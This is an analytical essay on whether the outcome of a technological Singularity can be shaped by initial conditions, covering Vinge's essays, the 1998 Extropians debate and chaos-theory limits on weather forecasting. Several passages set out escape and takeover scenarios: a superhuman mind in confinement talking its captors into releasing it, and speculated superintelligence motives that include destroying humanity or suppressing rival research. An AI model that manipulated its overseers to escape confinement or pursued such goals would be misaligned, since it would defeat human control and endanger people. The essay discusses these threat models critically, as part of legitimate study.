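# Can the outcome of a technological Singularity be shaped by choosing its initial conditions?

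## Vinge's proposal and the difficulty in it

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical transition in which people create minds more intelligent than their own, and those minds then take over invention. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known form at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected the transition within thirty years and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Writers on the subject now use "superintelligence" for any mind or system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

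Vinge based his case for a sharp break on speed. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection can test them, whereas people run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He reasoned that minds able to run such trials much faster still would be as different from present humans as humans are from the lower animals. They would also build still better minds, at shorter and shorter intervals. The statistician I. J. Good had described this runaway process in the 1960s as an "intelligence explosion", with the proviso that the first such machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge doubted this proviso, writing that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

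Vinge took the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics, where it means a point where a simple model stops working. He stressed to his critics in 1998 that nothing in his version becomes infinite, and its only connection to black holes is the metaphor.

### Why prevention and confinement fail, on Vinge's account

Vinge accepted that the Singularity might never happen. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against machine minds, and if single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain. But he held that if the transition can happen, competition will make it happen. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so whoever forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

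That argument concerns only whether the transition happens. A ban that gives a rival the lead still makes a fairly large difference, because it changes who leads.

Eric Drexler, an early writer on nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman devices behind physical barriers or rules and examining their results from outside. Vinge argued against barriers by comparing the device to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. In one week of the captors' time, the prisoner would have about 19,000 years to devise "helpful advice" that would lead to escape. He argued against rules built into the machine's mind by returning to competition. Rules strict enough for safety would make the device weaker than an unrestricted rival, and people would choose the rival. Neither argument is a proof, because the first assumes that the captors will act on what the prisoner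 tells them, and the second assumes that safe rules would greatly reduce the device's ability, a loss Vinge did not try to estimate.

### The nudge and the wall

Vinge thought people could still influence the outcome, because they start the process and even the largest avalanche has a small trigger. "We have the freedom to establish initial conditions," he wrote, and so to make things happen in less hostile ways than they otherwise might. In physics, initial conditions are the state of a system at the start of the process being studied. Here they cover the social, economic, technical and physical state of the world when the transition begins. Vinge cautioned that, as with avalanches, the right nudge may not be clear.

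Vinge thought intelligence amplification, his name for raising human ability through networks, interfaces and computer partners, was an easier route than pure AI, and one that people could take themselves. In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly changed version for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, Vinge (1993) admitted that he had hoped this route would offer clearly safer approaches but had not found any. Amplified individuals might form a "rather sinister elite". Humans also have an evolved habit of treating competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced person. If people could tailor the Singularity, he would ask for humans to become their own successors and for those who stay unaltered to be treated benignly. But he had no link between that outcome and anything people could do in the 1990s.

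In the same essay, he gave a reason to think that nobody can supply the link. Science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to it soon. A decade earlier, in a passage reproduced in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he had written of a stone wall across any clear view of the future. Vinge (2007) went further in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, saying that events beyond the Singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm, which almost by definition makes long-term thinking impractical. He devoted the rest of that talk to futures without a Singularity, where he thought planning beyond fifty years might have practical importance.

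The advice about initial conditions and the wall do not sit easily together. The conflict runs as follows:

1. To choose a starting condition for the sake of an end is to prefer one start to another because it makes that end more likely.
2. Such a preference needs some belief about how ends depend on starts.
3. Where the end lies beyond the Singularity, this is a belief about the world afterwards.
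4. If nobody can know anything about that world, nobody has grounds for the belief, and one start is as good a guess as another.

The second step requires much less knowledge than a forecast does. A driver who fastens her seat belt doesn't know whether or how she will crash that day, only that belted drivers tend to fare better in crashes. Comparative knowledge of this kind is enough to base a choice on, and Vinge's own wording, in which some ways of arriving are "less inimical than others", is also comparative. The difficulty therefore has full force only if we can't see past the Singularity well enough to rank initial conditions even roughly.

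### Three claims under one word

The economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, put Vinge's idea to 34 people in 1998, and 13 of them sent comments. One was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose comment reappears in Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*. Bostrom complained that people used "the singularity" for at least three distinct claims. He called them verticality, the claim that technological progress becomes extremely fast; superintelligence, the claim that people will create minds beyond the human level; and unpredictability, the claim that past a certain point people cannot know what the world will be like. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but some could be true without the others.

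Superintelligence does no damage to the proposal, since the arrival of such minds is the very event that Vinge wanted people to shape. Verticality does less damage than one might think. A demolition crew brings down a tower block in a few seconds, far too fast for anyone to intervene, and still decides beforehand which way it falls. Speed removes the chance of correction on the way and leaves the choice at the start where it was. (Vinge himself treated Verticality as a plausible side effect of superintelligence.)

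Bostrom pointed out that anyone who really believed the Singularity was unpredictable would have no reason to try to make it go well. He thought the claim of unpredictability far too strong, partly because he expected the builders' values to carry over into what they build. In 1998 Vinge defended only a milder version, in which progress after the Singularity is less understandable than past progress, and that version still allows some foresight.

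Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly see the event as a horizon, which recedes as one moves towards it. The limit on what can be foreseen therefore depends on who is observing. The people who must set the initial conditions still face that limit, because they have not become greater than human.

### How outcomes depend on starts

On 11 February 1873, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell read a paper on free will to a Cambridge discussion club. The paper, *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will*, distinguishes stable conditions from unstable ones. A system is in a stable condition when a tiny change now makes only a tiny difference later, and in an unstable condition when a tiny change now can make a sizeable difference within a limited time. People know the present only approximately, so they cannot predict what an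 unstable system will do.

Physicists say a system that follows fixed rules has **sensitive dependence** on initial conditions, or chaos, when tiny differences in its starting state grow into large ones. Pinball is a familiar example. Two balls launched almost identically strike the first bumper at slightly different points, leave it at slightly different angles, and hit different bumpers next. After a few more bounces their paths are very different, even though chance has played no part.

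A cup of tea, by contrast, cools to room temperature within an hour or two, whether it was poured scalding or merely hot. Room temperature is an **attractor**, a state (or set of states) towards which a system moves from many different starting points. As the system nears the attractor, the differences between those starting points disappear.

A **conserved quantity** stays the same however the system develops. Physicists mainly have in mind the total energy in a closed system, but the money in a private poker game is also an example. Who ends up with the money depends on the cards, which nobody can predict, but the total stays the same as long as no one adds to it or leaves early. The total is also a **constraint**, a condition that rules out some outcomes without selecting one of the rest, because no player can go home with more than all of it. The players set the total when they agreed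 how much each would bring. A starting choice about a conserved quantity can therefore hold however disordered everything else becomes.

Setting initial conditions is a one-off choice, whereas **feedback correction** means repeatedly observing what happens and adjusting to it. No initial push, however exact, would send an empty bicycle across town, but a child can ride one there by making small corrections along the way. The bicycle's instability even helps the rider, because a slight lean is enough to turn it.

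Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, came close to the same distinction when he contrasted two speeds of transition. A soft takeoff lasts years, and he hoped that people with amplified intelligence might keep up with it and exercise some control over events. A hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He compared its precursors to those of an avalanche or an earthquake, and thought it quite possibly beyond any rational planning. This is a problem for his 1993 advice, because the starting choice matters more in a hard takeoff, when people cannot correct it later as they could in a soft one, and Vinge had the least hope of planning for a hard takeoff.

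Maxwell applied his distinction beyond physics. He called the places where small causes have large effects "singular points" (an older and more modest use of the word than Vinge's). His examples include a rock loosened by frost on a mountainside, a spark that sets a forest on fire, and a little word that starts a war. He thought that beings of higher rank have more of these points, and that all great human achievements depend on using them when they occur. His only evidence for extending the idea to human affairs was his examples. He also held that singular points are isolated, so human conduct is often predictable, especially in crowds and in people of settled character. If he was right, a nudge could matter only at rare moments, and someone who wants to give one must first recognise the moment.

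A push at a singular point has great effects because the system is unstable, but that instability also prevents the person pushing from calculating them. Two of Maxwell's other illustrations make this difficulty less severe. An imperceptible deviation may decide which of two valleys a traveller on a watershed enters, but someone with a map can know what lies in each. Gun-cotton, an explosive, sometimes went off under conditions that chemists understood poorly. They mainly looked for a kind that would not explode by itself, even with small irregularities in manufacture and storage, and tested it at length. This moved the whole system away from the singular point without requiring them to predict any single explosion. It did require repeated trials, and a Singularity may offer only one.

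### Three possibilities

The world after a Singularity might turn out the same whatever the initial conditions, just as a cup of tea ends at room temperature however hot it was when poured. Vinge believed something similar about the Singularity's arrival, since he thought competition would lead to it from every starting point he could think of. If this were also true of the world that follows, careful preparation would be wasted.

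The outcome might instead depend on the initial conditions in ways that nobody can foresee, as in pinball. Choices made beforehand would then have enormous effects, but the people making them could not tell which choices would lead to the outcome they wanted. Vinge comes close to conceding this when he says that the right nudge may not be clear.

Alternatively, the outcome might depend on the initial conditions in ways that people can partly foresee. Transpolitica's discussion of the Singularity gives the example of a terrorist who wires a nuclear bomb to a trigger set off by an unpredictable radioactive decay. People can't predict when the bomb will explode, but they know the explosion will be devastating, which is reason enough to want it dismantled. People can deliberately shape the outcome only if they have partial foresight of this kind, and only as far as that foresight extends.

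Each of these descriptions can apply to a different aspect of the same process. For example, ski patrols use small explosive charges to set off avalanches before the lifts open. The snow will end up lower down the mountain whatever they do, and no one can calculate where a particular block will come to rest, but the patrol can control how many skiers are underneath.

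## The debate of 1997–1998: can anything be known about the world afterwards?

Nobody has observed a Singularity, so there are no past cases to learn from in trying to steer one, as ski patrols have with avalanches. In 1997 and 1998, members of the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology, argued over whether anyone could know anything about the world after a Singularity. The sharpest exchange came in July 1998. In September, Hanson followed his collection of comments on Vinge's idea with a two-week discussion on the list, which Vinge joined.

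A reply to the sceptics can show that something is knowable about the world after a Singularity and still not help anyone choose the initial conditions. A fact about the future helps with a choice only if it bears on which option is better. Everyone knows that the Sun will rise on the morning after an election, but this gives nobody a reason to vote for either candidate, because the Sun will rise whoever wins.

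### The case for total ignorance

Vinge had compared people facing a posthuman world to goldfish facing ours. The comparison implies that people lack the ability to understand such a world, not just information about it. Someone who knows nothing about banking can learn about it from a book, but a goldfish can't. If the comparison holds, no amount of research before the Singularity will help people understand the world after it.

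Dan Clemmensen, a member of the list, made a similar claim in terms of probability. He expected the Singularity to begin when at least one person working closely with a computer became part of a single superintelligence, which would then grow by adding computing power over the internet. But Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, held that nobody could assign a probability to any physically possible thing it might do next. He therefore had little interest in forecasts beyond the Singularity, though he was very interested in forecasts up to its arrival.

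When Hanson asked what he meant, Clemmensen admitted that anyone can pick a number between 0 and 1. His point was that nobody can defend the number they pick. He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence will be so much more intelligent than people that they may not be able to comprehend its motives, let alone predict them.
2. It will be so capable that only the laws of physics limit what it can do.
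3. What it does will therefore depend on its motives.
4. People can imagine some possible motives, but they can't list them all and have no rational method for weighing one against another.

He gave seven examples of motives, each with an action that might follow. A superintelligence that wanted to raise its intelligence quickly might rebuild the solar system as a computer. One that wanted to die might destroy itself, and one that decided superintelligences were bad might destroy both itself and humanity. One that thought humanity wonderful as it is might go into hiding and suppress any research that could produce a rival. The outcomes range from extinction to a world in which nobody notices any change. Clemmensen asked how he could assign a probability to each motive and to each step from motive to action. He also wondered whether human ideas of motive and action would apply to such a mind.

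Hanson (1998), in the same thread, objected that one person not seeing how to calculate a black hole's temperature doesn't mean nobody can. Clemmensen replied that he could look up the method, or ask an expert, and then check the result from first principles. But he said there are no experts on superintelligent motives, and he didn't think anyone could reliably judge what experts said about human motives either.

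Eugene Leitl, his main ally, agreed. Hanson asked Leitl whether his forecasts for 2098 would be no more accurate, on average, than those of an ancestor writing in 1898. In a passage that Clemmensen quotes, Leitl answered that this was essentially so, assuming that 2098 comes after the Singularity. He said people could safely rule out only what breaks the laws of physics, and he thought this ruled out very little.

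Leitl (1998), in another post to the thread, went further and called it dangerous to believe in useful forecasts across decades of dramatic growth, because they create the illusion of a sensible strategy. If he was right, Vinge's advice could do harm, since people who trust a false forecast may take risks they would avoid if they knew they couldn't predict the outcome. Leitl did want models of the period before the Singularity, so that people could keep adjusting their course as it approached, which is a form of feedback correction. But the last adjustment before the Singularity is also a choice of initial conditions, and on Leitl's view people would have no useful forecast to guide it.

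Clemmensen conceded that Hanson would do better than a forecaster of 1898 such as Mark Twain, who would probably have considered only human futures. But he thought this still left people with a "uniform probability distribution" over everything physically possible. That was a slip, because equal probabilities also need defending. If each of his seven motives is equally likely and leads to the action he listed, the chance that the superintelligence deliberately wipes out humanity is one in seven. If we instead sort the same futures into those in which it does this and those in which it doesn't, and treat the two groups as equally likely, the chance is one in two. Someone with no basis for weighing futures has no basis for preferring either method. Clemmensen's objection is stronger in its original form, which is that nobody can defend any probabilities, including equal ones.

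### What total ignorance would cost

Bostrom pointed out that total unpredictability would remove every reason to try to make the Singularity go well. A determined sceptic could accept that consequence, but Clemmensen did not quite do so. In July he had said that he was hoping for a benevolent superintelligence and that the potential benefit was worth the risk, a judgement that no one can defend without defending some probabilities. Vinge could resolve the conflict between his wall and his advice by giving up either one, so Bostrom needed further arguments to show that Vinge should give up the wall.

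Eliezer Yudkowsky, who hoped to build a superintelligence himself, gave a reason to pursue the Singularity without knowing what would follow. In *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that some generation would sooner or later face a choice between Singularity and extinction. He described the world as "dynamically unstable", with positive feedbacks that destabilise it further, and thought this left people only one decision they could make effectively. He also wrote that nobody can find out what governs life after the Singularity without bringing it about. His argument may justify choosing the Singularity over extinction, but it doesn't help with choosing the initial conditions, which was the subject of Vinge's advice.

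Bostrom also listed some things he thought people could predict with reasonable confidence. He expected a superintelligence to colonise space in a sphere that grows at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If many independent agents were competing, people could use economic reasoning to predict some of what they did. Which of a few end states the world settled into might depend on the builders' values, an idea he called the track hypothesis.

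He distinguished prediction from understanding. We can predict much of a mind's behaviour even if the mind is incomprehensible to us, as a dog knows that a packed suitcase means its owner is leaving but has no idea what a holiday is. People might likewise know that a superintelligence was going to fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible, without being able to work out what physical structures would do this or imagine how it would feel.

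The growing sphere would be a fact about the distant future, but if it follows from almost any initial conditions, it doesn't help us choose among them. It is also open to doubt, because Clemmensen objected that Hanson's mathematical model of colonisation, which is based on competition and selection, assumes a superintelligence that wants to expand and is not the only one. At the end of the September discussion, Mitchell Porter joked that he had worked out what would happen by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin, which came down against the growing sphere (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Of Bostrom's predictions, the one about builders' values would help most with choosing initial conditions, because it connects something people might control beforehand with something they care about afterwards.

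### Fog or cliff

Hanson thought that knowledge of the future fades gradually, and he saw nothing comparable to the Earth's horizon, beyond which good eyesight is suddenly useless. Only a tiny fraction of human knowledge takes the form of equations derived from first principles, so the lack of a textbook on superintelligent motives doesn't show that people know nothing relevant. Expertise also doesn't come with a stated range of years to which it applies. He claimed that the best experts on banking and art already knew things relevant to those fields after the Singularity. People in 1998 knew more about the year 2098 than people in 1898 had, and he expected them to know still more ten years later.

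Clemmensen answered that a single superintelligence would probably have no use for banking. Human art differs in kind from art as chimpanzees understand it, so a superintelligence's art might be unlike anything human. He also noted that humanity's accumulated insight had produced communism and Freudian psychology. He thought the only relevant thing people had learned since 1898 was that a Singularity was likely.

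In the reply about banking, Clemmensen conceded, seemingly without noticing, that we can know something about the world afterwards. If a lone superintelligence has no use for banks because it has nobody to lend to, then banks might survive where several parties have separate resources. Choosing initial conditions requires conditional forecasts of this kind. Whether the transition produces one dominant mind or many may depend on how it starts.

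Still, foresight that fades gradually may not reach far enough to be useful. Headlights also fade gradually with distance, and a driver who goes too fast will see some obstacles too late to avoid them. Hanson's argument is strongest as a case for research. He wrote that even if people knew nothing about a subject, it would take a much stronger argument to show that they couldn't learn something by trying.

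If the goldfish comparison were sound, it would be that stronger argument. Hanson attacked it in his comment on Vinge by denying that minds stand on a single ladder, each unable to understand those well above it. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims, and restricted systems, which can't. Goldfish fail to understand us apparently because they are incapable of any abstract thought. People are capable of it, and a group can often grasp what one person can't.

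Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, added that the sciences of mind already let people imagine many kinds of possible minds and work out when somebody would want to build each kind. This work would be futile only if the important minds depended on concepts that people can never grasp, and he found that hard to believe. He quoted another list member, Damien Sullivan, who found the idea incoherent for AI in particular. Sullivan reasoned that people expect AI to be possible because they think a general-purpose computer can do whatever a mind does, so they can't also assume that an AI would do something no such computer can.

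Leitl pointed out that insects perceive vastly more than viroids, which are small infectious pieces of genetic material, and thought it presumptuous to suppose that nothing could surpass people by a similar margin. But Hanson distinguishes between kinds of mind, so a difference in scale doesn't answer him. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition. He had also come to find a less radical possibility more plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is not much deeper than a person but draws on extraordinarily good intuition.

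However, people who can follow an explanation can't necessarily predict what it explains. A club chess player may understand a grandmaster's commentary on every move of a game and still have had no chance of finding the moves. Hanson granted that people are slow and have limited, unreliable memories, and a forecast that takes ten thousand years to work out will not guide anyone's choice. He removed the main reason for thinking that research into the world afterwards must fail, but he did not show that it will succeed soon enough to be useful.

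### What insects know about people

The programmer Hal Finney accepted that posthumans might be to people as people are to insects, but he drew a more hopeful conclusion than the one drawn from goldfish. Insects probably don't understand anything, so their failure to understand people is weak evidence that people couldn't understand posthumans. Finney proposed looking instead at the model of the world embodied in insects' behaviour. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to, even if it does all this mechanically. He asked whether this model also works on people, at the level of detail that it covers.

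Insects can often anticipate some of what humans do without understanding human thought. Butterflies flee from large animals, including humans, some of whom do try to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have lived alongside people with great success while knowing nothing of laws or music. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour without coming close to understanding posthuman thought.

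This reply is closer to what a person choosing initial conditions needs, because the butterfly knows what to do. Its knowledge covers only the few facts about humans that affect it. But butterflies acquired that knowledge through natural selection, which killed enormous numbers of less cautious insects, and people facing a single Singularity can't learn that way. Such knowledge also fails when humans do something new. Instincts that served moths well for millions of years now keep them circling street lamps all night. Finney picked insects that thrive around people, and a fair count would also include those that lost their habitat to ploughing, which they couldn't prevent by escaping quickly from large animals.

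### What physics rules out

The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of Hanson's commentators, thought that people who called the future unknowable set too high a standard for prediction. On his account, people can predict something if they have grounds for giving different probabilities to different outcomes. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. By this standard, a sceptic has to argue that no evidence favours any future over another.

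Nielsen's main counter-evidence was that physics rules out some futures. Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, implies that anyone able to signal faster than light could also send messages into the past. For this and other reasons, faster-than-light signalling is very probably impossible for any mind, however intelligent. In 1982 two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics rules out a machine that copies unknown quantum states. They used only basic facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so people may find further limits on future technology without discovering new physics. Nielsen also gave an example from computer science, a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, which no computer, ordinary or quantum, can solve efficiently.

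Leitl had already granted that people can rule out outcomes that break physical law, but he thought this a weak constraint. Nielsen in effect replied that people have barely begun to work out how much physical law excludes. He conceded that his examples were arguably not very interesting. He was also unsure how much anyone could say about social, political and economic institutions, given how badly forecasters do with the existing ones.

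These limits are the same for all initial conditions, so by themselves they give no reason to choose one set over another. They can still be useful in planning. For example, nobody on Earth can interfere with a colony four light years away in less than four years, so anyone planning a distant refuge could count on that delay.

Nielsen also questioned whether a superintelligence would take over everything that people care about. Humans and bacteria can each be called dominant on Earth, depending on what one means by dominance. A superintelligence might occupy a niche that people hardly use, leaving human life elsewhere as predictable as it was before. Vinge thought this plausible and suggested that the best minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, but he added that second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck here with us. Neither suggested how people could make this separation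 more likely.

### Scarcity and values

In July 1997, a year before the main argument, Mitchell Porter asked the list what might stay the same after a Singularity. Sandberg (1997), in *Re: After the Singularity*, started his answer with the laws of physics. He reasoned that conservation laws seem to imply limits, which will probably lead to scarcity, so some kind of economics may still apply, especially if reproduction outpaces the supply of resources. He also expected ideas to keep spreading from mind to mind, perhaps in new forms.

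Porter had suggested that everything else might depend on the goals of whichever beings came through first. Sandberg agreed. When Porter asked what the use of the new technologies would depend on, he answered, "Values." He could imagine a Singularity in which diversity grows as ideas multiply, mutate and compete, and another in which one person becomes a superintelligence and consumes the solar system. The values present at the time would partly determine the outcome in the first case and wholly determine it in the second.

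Scarcity, like the speed of light, is the same whatever the initial conditions, but it gives people something to choose when combined with values. If matter and energy are limited, using them for one purpose takes them away from another, and somebody's values decide how they are used. Scarcity is a safer prediction than the economics that Sandberg tentatively drew from it, because a lone superintelligence would have nobody to trade with but would still have to decide what to do with a finite supply.

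The assumption most open to doubt is that values present at the start will last. Hanson proposed predicting the motives of future minds from selection, which favours some motives over others, and from legacy, the tendency of descendants to keep their ancestors' motives. Clemmensen objected that selection needs a population, and he expected only one superintelligence to matter. He also doubted legacy, because a superintelligence would control its own motives. It might keep the ones it started with, but he thought this was not certain "or even likely". He then saw that he had broken his own rule, and added that he could not assign it a probability either way.

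For someone choosing initial conditions, this is the most serious part of the objection. If a superintelligence may discard its first motives in unforeseeable ways, nobody can rely on the results of careful work on those motives. But being able to change its motives does not give a superintelligence a reason to change them. Clemmensen himself described choosing as being motivated, so a superintelligence that chose new motives would have to act on motives it already had, and those might depend on its builders.

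Leitl raised a different threat to Sandberg's view, which was that selection could override whatever values were there at the start. The smallest possible self-copying machines, known as "gray goo", might outcompete everything more complex and prevent it from evolving again. That end state would be an attractor. Leitl offered this only as a possibility, along with individuals on the scale of stars.

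### What Vinge kept

Vinge noted that most doubters he had talked to before had questioned whether people could build human-level minds at all, whereas the commentators mostly attacked his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. In response to their criticism, he reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence could plausibly be created if technical progress continues for another few years, and that progress would then take forms "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". When he repeated this on the list on 16 September, in a post that Finney and colleagues include, he added that it leaves the form of the posthuman world entirely open, though he liked to speculate about that world, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so.

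By 7 September, Vinge had mostly satisfied Hanson that he didn't mean "unknowable" literally, and Hanson moved the dispute to timing. He supposed most thoughtful people would agree that a billion more years of progress could produce a world that is very hard to envision. Vinge's radical claim was that much the same could happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson asked for an analysis to support this claim but didn't get one that satisfied him. On 16 September he gave up, concluding that Vinge seemed to mean little more by "singularity" than that big changes will come with superhumans.

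Vinge's advice would be useless if we could know nothing about the world after the Singularity, but "less understandable" is a much weaker claim. It is a good reason to trust forecasts of that world less than forecasts of ordinary progress. However, it doesn't specify which things will be hard to foresee, so we might still foresee the few that matter for a choice. Vinge was still drawn to the stronger claim, though he now defended it only as an intuition.

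One of Vinge's reasons for keeping the word "singularity" raises a separate difficulty, which is that people may not know whom they are choosing for. Hanson's critics and allies had mostly assumed that they would. On 19 September, Vinge compared the coming change to the growth of a four-cell embryo into a child. One could call the child an enhanced embryo, but the change is so large that it seems odd to say that the embryo has simply moved on to better things. If minds can split and merge, it may be hard to say which later beings count as us, and so what a good outcome for us would be.

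In 1998 Vinge was less sceptical in practice than his intuition suggested. He wrote that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer", and named a hard takeoff during an arms race as one of the few really deadly developments. He imagined two states with military programmes, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win permanently, and each spying on the other with ever better technology. In the final hours both would take very large risks, and the result might be extinction. Vinge could rank one set of initial conditions below another without predicting the world after the Singularity, because frightened people would make the fatal decisions before it.

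## The weather: unpredictable in detail, bounded by its energy input

The list members of 1998 could not settle how fast predictions become less accurate, because nobody had ever checked a forecast about a world after a Singularity. Meteorologists check their forecasts every day, and they can simulate the same storm many times from slightly different starting conditions to measure how quickly the simulations diverge.

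### Lorenz's model

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation from a value in an earlier run, typing 0.506 where the computer had used 0.506127. The two values differed by only one part in four thousand, but the new run came to differ completely from the old one (Silver, *Beyond Popular Science*, 2026).

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, found the same behaviour in a much simpler system, a layer of fluid between a warm floor and a cooler ceiling. Warm fluid rises, cools at the top and sinks, so the layer turns over in rolls. Three numbers describe its state. X is the strength of the overturning, and its sign gives the direction. Y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents. Z measures how far the temperature departs from an even fall between floor and ceiling. Their rates of change are:

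dX/dt = 10(Y − X)

dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

The number r stands for the strength of the heating. The fluid stays still when r is below 1. Above 1, it can turn over steadily in either direction, but this steady motion becomes unstable above about 24.74. Lorenz set r to 28. The products XZ and XY arise because the moving fluid carries heat with it. Lorenz (1975) thought this process, called advection, was the most important cause of unpredictability in the real atmosphere too.

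Lorenz started the simulated fluid almost at rest. It came close to steady overturning, then swung about that state more and more widely. After about 1,650 steps, it began to reverse direction at irregular intervals. On a graph, the path circles one point a few times, crosses over to circle a second point, and crosses back, without settling into a cycle. The loops look like the wings of a butterfly.

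Paths that began far from the wings soon reached them, so the wings are an attractor. They contain infinitely many states, whereas a cup of tea ends up in just one. Two layers of fluid that start almost alike will both soon be on the wings, but at some later moment one may be turning clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The starting point therefore determines when the fluid visits particular states, but has no lasting effect on which ones it visits.

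Lorenz also argued more generally that small differences must grow in the real atmosphere. Winds and temperatures stay within limits, so the atmosphere must eventually come very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, it would then repeat what it did the first time, and the weather would run in cycles, which it doesn't. Lorenz admitted that this argument treats the atmosphere as a finite system, which is not how people usually think of it. The argument also doesn't show how fast differences grow, so as far as he could tell in 1963, useful forecasts might end after a few days or a few centuries.

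### The prediction horizon

In a chaotic system, a small error grows on average by the same factor in each equal stretch of time, like a debt at compound interest. If the error at the start is δ and the growth rate is λ, the error after time t is δe^(λt). A forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error that its user can tolerate. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the time T at which this happens:

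T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

When Δ is as large as the range of possible outcomes, T is the **prediction horizon**, and a forecast beyond it is no better than a guess based on the time of year. The **Lyapunov time**, 1/λ, is the time in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7, and an error doubles in about 69% of that time.

If errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days, λ is 0.69/1.5, or about 0.46 per day. Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely divides δ by 1,000, which adds (ln 1,000)/λ = 6.9/0.46, or about 15 days, to the horizon. Adding another 15 days would require measurements a million times more precise than the first ones. RealClimate (2008), a website run by climate scientists, notes that even with a perfect model, each halving of the initial error extends the useful forecast by only one doubling time.

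Hanson's case for research looks weaker in a system like this. More research extends foresight, but at this growth rate each extra day of foresight requires measurements about 1.6 times as precise.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. As Lorenz (1982) explained, researchers usually estimate it by running a model from two similar states and treating one run as the truth and the other as the forecast. In 1966 one of the first global models gave an estimate of five days. In 1972 Lorenz put it at about three days for the position and strength of large storms. The growth rate that Silver gives for weather implies about 1.4 days.

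The rate also varies with the state of the atmosphere. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) shows this with Lorenz's three equations. From some starting points a small patch of uncertainty hardly grows, and from others it soon covers both wings of the Lorenz attractor. Weather centres therefore typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starts. If the forecasts stay close together, the weather is in a predictable state. Some aid agencies now send supplies to a region when the forecast probability of a disaster passes a threshold set in advance, so they can act without knowing whether the disaster will happen.

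### A limit that better measurement cannot move

In the three-equation model, anyone can predict as far ahead as they like by making the initial error small enough. In 1969 Lorenz argued that this isn't true of the real atmosphere. Errors in small motions, such as the eddies within a storm's clouds, double faster than errors in large motions, such as the storm itself, and then spread to the larger ones. Better instruments would remove the larger errors and leave the smaller ones, which grow faster. In the formula, λ rises as δ shrinks.

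Palmer illustrates the argument with a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air within each box as uniform. Suppose it predicts storms seven days ahead, and its owners then halve the size of the boxes. If errors in the newly visible motions grow twice as fast, the owners gain three and a half days, half of what they had before. The next halving gains half as much again, and so on:

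7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Even infinitely many halvings would only double the original horizon. Lorenz estimated that the motions of single clouds could be predicted at most about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

Nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion have this property. Palmer links the question to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's unsolved prize problems. The limit also depends on how much energy the small motions hold, and disappears if energy falls off too steeply from large motions to small. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, critics of Lorenz's calculation mainly objected that he combined equations for two-dimensional flow with an energy distribution unsuited to them.

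Small motions may also matter less in practice than the butterfly effect suggests. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined sets of simulations of two winter storms. They found that the initial errors were largest in the broadest patterns, and concluded that such errors may often limit regional weather forecasts. Better observation could reduce these broad errors, but no observing network will ever record every eddy.

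### A test with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested whether any starting state would lead a model to the weather that actually followed. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind forecasting model trained on reconstructions of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. They ran it from the best estimate of the atmosphere's state on a given date, compared the forecast with what happened, and calculated how to change each starting value to reduce the error. They repeated this many times with the adjusted values, gradually lengthening the period the forecast had to match. They did this for two starting times on each day of 2020, or 732 in all.

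Adjusting the initial conditions cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent, and even the worst case improved by 77 per cent. For 61 of the dates, Vonich and Hakim matched 32 days of weather. These forecasts kept useful skill for 27.5 days and some detectable skill for 33. The adjustments were about as large as weather centres' usual errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere.

Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because finding the right initial conditions required knowing the weather of the following weeks. This matters for Vinge's advice because, although initial conditions that lead to the outcome people want may well exist, people need some way to recognise them beforehand.

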